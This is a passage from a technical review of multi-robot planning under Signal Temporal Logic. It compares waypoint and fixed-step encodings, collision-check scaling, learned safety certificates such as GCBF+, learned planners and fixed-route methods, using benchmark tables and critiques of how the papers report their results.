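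Suppose two robots drive side by side in parallel lanes 2 apart. Each has a radius of 0.2 and an error bound of 0.1, so their centres need to be 0.6 apart and there is plenty of room. If their segments are 4 long, the rule asks for 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 between the midpoints. The midpoints are only 2 apart, so the program rejects the plan. With segments of length 1 it asks for 1.6 and accepts. (A linear program would measure distance by adding up the differences in x and y, or in some other way that uses only straight lines. With that sum the rule asks for about 4.85 and 1.85, and the answers are the same.)

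The longest segment possible here under the rule is 1.4 units. Two robots driving 12 units side by side would each need nine segments, although one segment would be enough to describe the motion. The solver can instead stagger the robots, which may delay one of them. S2M2's rectangles avoid this problem because a rectangle around one lane leaves the other lane free at any segment length.

As in the 2021 paper, the rule covers only segments, not parked robots. Making all paths end at T would fix this too, since a parked robot would then have a zero-length segment for the remaining time.

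### Waypoints or fixed time steps

The usual alternative for STL is model predictive control (MPC), which divides time into fixed steps, chooses the robot's inputs at each step up to a horizon, and typically solves the problem again as the robot moves. Donzé and Raman's toolbox can work this way. The number of 0/1 variables grows with the number of steps, so a 300-second task with one-second steps has 300 sets of variables even if the robot drives straight ahead most of the time.

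With waypoints, the number of 0/1 variables grows with K², where K is the number of segments, because the planner may have to check, for each segment, whether every other segment falls in a time window. Ten segments make 100 combinations, regardless of the task's duration. Collision avoidance adds K² combinations for every pair of robots, so four robots with ten segments each have 600 of these. Waypoints therefore work better than fixed steps for long tasks with few turns, and worse for short tasks with intricate motion.

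Le and colleagues measured this trade-off for a single robot, using one-second steps for the rival method. Their program also maximises how far the plan can shift in time without breaking the rules, so its variable counts differ from those of the 2022 planner. The table gives the smallest number of waypoints that let them find their best plan, and how long the solver took to find it.

| Task | Waypoints | 0/1 variables | Time | Fixed steps | 0/1 variables | Time |
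|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Blocks-1 | 23 | 7,724 | 14 s | 100 | 7,215 | 95 s |
| Multi-Blocks-2 | 27 | 18,646 | 160 s | 300 | 48,275 | 630 s |
| Door-Puzzle-1 | 25 | 7,383 | 27 s | 100 | 5,537 | 78 s |
| Door-Puzzle-2 | 40 | 14,085 | 904 s | 200 | 111,986 | no plan in 1,000 s |

The waypoint method needed slightly more 0/1 variables on the two 100-second tasks and far fewer on the longer ones, roughly in line with the theory. Multi-Blocks-2 needs fewer variables than K² growth would imply because most of its formula is simple "always avoid" rules. A rule with a single temporal operator needs checking only from the first segment, so the number of variables it adds grows with K rather than K². The waypoint method was faster on all four tasks, including the two where it had more 0/1 variables, so the variable count is only a rough guide to solving time.

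### The benchmarks and the hardware tests

Sun and colleagues compared their planner with an MPC-based method and an abstraction-based one, which plans over a discrete model of the robots and their surroundings. They used eight benchmarks, two versions each of four tasks, with up to four robots.

| Benchmarks | Task |
|---|---|
| stlcg-1, stlcg-2 | visit certain regions and avoid others |
| doorpuzzle-1, doorpuzzle-2 | collect the right key before going through each door |
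| rover-1, rover-2 | visit the observation regions, then transmit the results from another region, within limits on time and energy |
| wall-1, wall-2 | occupy all the goal regions by a deadline after passing through a bottleneck |

Their planner significantly outperformed the two rivals overall, but both were faster on wall-2. The collision rule may be part of the reason, because robots that pass through a bottleneck close together need short segments and therefore a larger K. The benchmarks are good evidence that waypoints suit long and complicated tasks, but weak evidence about large teams, since S2M2 had already planned for 60 robots with simpler goals.

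The run times also leave out the search for K, the number of segments a task needs, which the user does not know in advance. The 2020 algorithm adds segments until the solver succeeds, so every failed attempt adds to the total time. Starting with a high K can also be slow. On Door-Puzzle-1, Le and colleagues found no plan with fewer than 23 waypoints. With 23, the solver took 6 seconds to find a plan that could shift by only 0.2 seconds. With 25, it took 27 seconds and the margin rose to 9.7 seconds. With 30, it took 149 seconds and the margin did not improve further. Someone with a new task can therefore expect to wait longer than the published times, and the comparison with MPC, which has no K to find, is somewhat too favourable to waypoints.

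Sun and colleagues also ran plans on real robots in the Robotarium, a remote-access testbed at Georgia Tech. For these tests they estimated the tracking error bound from simulation. As with S2M2, simulations can miss the largest error, and real wheels can slip in ways that a simulator leaves out. The tests support the claim that the plans are practical, but the safety proof applies to those robots only if their actual tracking error stayed within the estimated bound.

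Writing the formulas takes training, which limits who can use such a planner. *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023), which Fan also co-wrote, used a language model to translate English instructions into STL and passed the result to the 2022 planner. With GPT-4 and two rounds of error correction, one for syntax and one for meaning, the system completed 79% of the rover cases and 100% of the wall cases. When GPT-4 instead divided the task into steps itself and used the planner only for the individual movements, the success rates were 0% and 47%. Most of the translation system's failures came from incorrect formulas, which the planner's proof cannot catch because it guarantees only that the robots satisfy the formula. Planning time was also a problem, and the tests counted any case that took more than 90 minutes as a failure.

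## After 2022: what it takes to plan for more robots

The 2022 planner needs K² collision checks for each pair of robots, where K is the number of segments per path. N robots form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is

N(N − 1)/2 × K².

With ten segments per robot, the number of checks grows from 600 for 4 robots to 49,600 for 32, and each check adds several 0/1 variables. Crowding can also increase the number of segments per robot, and doubling that number quadruples the number of checks.

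In *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the 2022 planner on two simple tasks, using robots that can change velocity instantly. The table also lists the number of checks, calculated from the formula.

| Robots | Task | Segments per robot | Collision checks | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | visit A | 6 | 108 | 11 s |
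| 3 | visit A, then B | 10 | 300 | 292 s |
| 5 | visit A | 6 | 360 | 211 s |
| 5 | visit A, then B | 10 | 1,000 | no plan in 50 minutes |

For the task of visiting A, going from three robots to five multiplied the number of checks by 3.3 and the planning time by 19. Mixed-integer programs for STL take exponential time in the worst case, as De Carli, Marchesini and Dimarogonas point out in *STL-GCS* (2026), so planning time can rise this steeply. The planner also ran out of time on all of the study's main tasks, which had 8 to 32 robots. Five robots is not a fixed limit, though, since the time also depends on the task and on K.

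A complicated formula can be a problem even without collision checks. In *Optimal Planning and Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Pan, Fang and Ren (2026) compared the 2022 method with their own sampling-based planner in three single-robot scenarios. The 2022 method was faster in one (1.9 seconds against 3.9 seconds) and slower in another (10.7 seconds against 3.4 seconds). They report no result for it in the third.

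### What a learned safety certificate proves

One way to avoid the checks is to leave collisions to the robots' controllers while the robots are moving. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, a paper from Fan's own group, do this with a learned safety certificate. A neural network computes a number h for each robot from the robot's surroundings, and h has to be negative whenever the robot is in a collision. A second network steers the robot so that

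dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If h starts at h(0) ≥ 0, it can never drop below h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative and the robot never collides.

The certificate also has to be negative in some states where nothing has collided yet, because a robot moving too fast may be unable to brake in time. To find such states, Zhang and colleagues simulate the current controller for a fixed number of time steps, 32 for most of their vehicles. They label a state safe if no collision follows, label it unsafe if the robot is already in a collision, and leave all other states unlabelled.

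Each robot's h depends only on what is within its sensing radius. Only a limited number of robots fit into that space without colliding, so the size of the whole team never enters the calculation. This is how a single certificate can cover a team of any size. According to the theorem, no robots will ever collide if these conditions hold:

- Every robot starts with h ≥ 0.
- No robot is in a collision when h ≥ 0 for the whole team.
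- The controls always satisfy the inequality above.
- Neighbours at the edge of the sensing radius have no effect on h, so h does not jump when one enters or leaves.

The model has no disturbance term, unlike that of S2M2, the 2021 planner.

Nobody has proved that the trained networks meet these conditions. Training penalises violations in sampled states, which leaves the same kind of gap as DryVR's sampled simulations. Zhang and colleagues write that formal verification of the networks is "difficult, if not impossible". They checked the condition about the sensing radius by plotting the weight that the network gives to each neighbour, which approaches zero at the edge of the radius. But the softmax that computes these weights never returns exactly zero, so the condition holds only approximately.

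The evidence for the trained controller therefore comes from tests. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 8 robots in about three hours and simulated it with up to 1,024. In one test, they packed more and more robots into the same area. Over 80% of the robots avoided collisions in teams of more than 1,000, but about 200 robots in a team of 1,024 could still have collided. Crowding also caused deadlocks, which the controller cannot resolve, so fewer robots reached their goals. In less crowded tests, with simpler vehicles and 128 obstacles, over 98% of 1,024 robots reached their goals safely. The largest team on real hardware was eight small drones. Six drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision.

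Fan has described the group's work in stronger terms, saying in a 2023 MIT profile that "we give every machine learning algorithm a proof" and that decentralised control allows for scale "without sacrificing safety". The group's theorem for this kind of certificate then covered only one team size at a time. In January 2025, in MIT News' *MIT engineers help multirobot systems stay in the safety zone*, Fan called GCBF+ "a shield, or safety filter" that lets each robot carry on with its mission. Fan also stressed that the controller reacts to current conditions instead of following a preplanned path, so it can adapt when they change. This is an advantage over the 2021 and 2022 planners, whose proofs no longer apply if something unforeseen gets in the way. But Fan's claims about proof and safety describe the theorem better than they describe the trained controller, which has no proof and became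 less safe in crowded tests.

### A learned planner for longer tasks

GCBF+ takes each robot to one goal, so it cannot by itself carry out a task with several steps. Eappen and colleagues added a neural planner that gives each robot a series of waypoints. One network computes a first waypoint for each robot from the robots' starting positions. A smaller network then computes each later waypoint from the one before it.

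Training rewards waypoints that satisfy the STL formula by a wide margin. It also penalises the distance between the waypoints and the places the robots reach under GCBF+, so the planner learns to avoid plans the controller cannot carry out. After training, planning requires no search and takes less than 0.1 seconds for 32 robots.

Since the 2022 planner had run out of time, the main comparison is with STLPY, a different MILP planner. STLPY plans for each robot separately, and in these tests it also relied on GCBF+ to prevent collisions. The table shows the results for 32 simulated cars.

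| Task | Learned planner: time | Success | STLPY: time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch (visit the goals of either of two rooms) | 0.03 s | 88% | 88 s | 18% |
| Cover (visit three places in any order) | 0.03 s | 84% | 40 s | 54% |
| Loop (keep revisiting three places) | 0.04 s | 86% | 112 s | 39% |
| Sequence (visit three places in order) | 0.08 s | 67% | 14 s | 59% |

STLPY's planning time roughly doubled each time the number of robots doubled. On the branch task, it took 22 seconds for 8 robots, 44 for 16 and 88 for 32. A MILP planner can therefore handle larger teams if it ignores collisions, but the controller then has to resolve conflicts between plans that were never coordinated, and in these tests it often failed.

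Eappen and colleagues report that their planner improved the success rate by an average of 65%. This figure averages relative gains over 12 comparisons, and the branch task with 32 robots accounts for almost half of it. The average gain is 24 percentage points. The success rate also depends heavily on the type of robot. When robots could change velocity instantly, the learned planner succeeded at least 97% of the time with 32 robots and no obstacles.

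The success rates are probably less favourable than they look. The paper describes them as percentages of 30 runs, but the exact figure for the branch task, 88.12%, would mean 26.4 successful runs. Every success rate for 32 robots is a multiple of 1/160, which suggests that the rates are the percentage of individual robots that succeeded across five teams of 32. If so, the chance that a whole team succeeds cannot be higher than these figures and may be much lower.

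The tests were also more lenient than the formulas. A robot moved on to its next waypoint only after reaching the previous one, and could take up to five times the planned duration, so the results show whether robots visited places in the right order but not whether they met strict deadlines. Collisions counted only until a robot finished its plan, because finished robots were blocking the goals. All robots had the same task, and the authors left teams with different tasks to future work.

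### Fixing the routes in advance

In *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), Liu, Majcherczyk and Pecora of Amazon Robotics kept the proof and made the problem smaller. Their method first uses an ordinary single-robot planner to find one or more candidate routes for each robot around the fixed obstacles. A MILP then chooses a route for each robot and decides how far along it the robot should be at each of a series of times. The solver no longer chooses positions, so it needs no obstacle constraints.

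The collision-avoidance rule covers only the stretches where two routes come too close together. Suppose robot 1's stretch runs from 4 to 6 metres along its route, and robot 2's from 7 to 9 metres along its own. Either robot 2 stays short of 7 metres until robot 1 has reached 6, or robot 1 stays short of 4 metres until robot 2 has reached 9. Pairs of routes that never come close need no rule, whereas the 2022 planner checks all pairs of segments.

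The program adapts the 2022 encoding but gives all robots the same waypoint times, whereas the 2022 planner gives each robot its own. A condition on several robots can therefore be true or false on a segment, and temporal operators can apply to it. This lets users set rules that the 2022 language cannot express, such as requiring that at most three robots are on a bridge at once, or that a robot bringing an empty cart waits until another has taken the full one away.

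Liu and colleagues compared the running times of the two methods. The new method can minimise either flowtime or makespan, which is the time when the last robot finishes.

| Task | Robots | Fixed routes, makespan | Fixed routes, flowtime | 2022 planner, flowtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit and stay in two regions | 1 | 0.6 s | not applicable | 0.2 s |
| Pass through a doorway | 4 | 2.1 s | 2.8 s | 22.5 s |
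| Cross a bridge, at most three at once | 9 | 3.1 s | 3.9 s | cannot express the task |
| Swap a full cart for an empty one | 2 | 1.7 s | 2.6 s | cannot express the task |
| Swap carts with escorts | 6 | 32.6 s | 247.6 s | cannot express the task |

On the single-robot task, the new method was slower because it spent most of its time on preparation, such as finding the route, and only 0.06 seconds solving the MILP. On the doorway task, the new method was eight times faster for the same objective, but it had only one candidate route per robot, whereas the 2022 planner also had to choose the routes. Planning for a complicated specification can still be slow with only six robots, as in the escort task.

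The tests also included larger teams, and the MILP's solving time did not increase much. But the number of doors increased along with the number of robots, so the number of conflict stretches grew only in proportion to the team. In the bridge test, the bridge was widened and the number of stretches stayed constant. If every route crosses every other, the number of rules again grows with N(N − 1)/2, and these tests did not cover that case.

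Fixed routes also rule out some solutions. A robot can wait on its route but cannot reverse or leave it, so it can pull into a recess to let another robot pass only if one of its candidate routes leads there.

The proof assumes that if all robots are within a distance ε of their planned progress at one time, the local controllers that drive them along their routes can always bring them within ε of the next target on time. This is a demanding assumption because the program limits only the average speed between targets. A robot that accelerates from rest at 0.5 m/s² to a top speed of 1 m/s falls 1 metre behind a target that moves at 1 m/s from the beginning. Either ε must be at least 1 metre, or the planner must use a lower speed limit and give the robot enough time to catch up. S2M2 handles this with a minimum segment duration, which this program does not have.

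Liu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for robots that may fall behind but never get more than ε ahead of schedule. If the system checks every robot's progress at each planned time, it will detect a delay before the team breaks any rule. It would then have to replan, which Liu and colleagues left to future work. De Carli and colleagues address the same problem for a single robot. Their planner and feedback controller use the same moving regions, and staying inside them is enough to satisfy the formula. When the robot drifts off its planned path, the controller prioritizes staying inside these regions.

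In *Sampling-Based Multi-Agent Path Planning Guided by Spatio-Temporal Logic Mission Objectives*, Kudalkar, Ponguluri and colleagues (2026) also narrow the choices before using a solver. They sample a network of possible movements for each drone, and the solver looks for a combination that satisfies rules about the drones' relative positions.

### Fifty robots with simpler tasks

In *Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning via Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Local Cost Map Learning*, Raxit, Newaz and colleagues (2026) returned to planning for each robot separately and resolving collisions as they appear. They use conflict-based search, which Chen and colleagues rejected in favour of priorities when designing S2M2. Their planner solved every benchmark instance, with up to 50 robots on four maps. It is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a plan exists, the chance of finding it approaches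 100% as the search continues.

The planner checks for collisions by evaluating an STL formula at 0.1-second time steps. Two robots approaching each other, each at its top speed of 1 m/s, get 0.2 metres closer between steps, so the required separation has to allow for that.

Although the planner uses STL, the benchmark tasks only required robots to reach their goals and avoid collisions, so the results do not show that it can plan tasks with ordering rules for 50 robots. S2M2 had already planned such reach-and-avoid tasks for 60 robots. Raxit and colleagues write that exact STL planners fail beyond six robots, but they did not include the 2022 planner among the nine they tested against their own.
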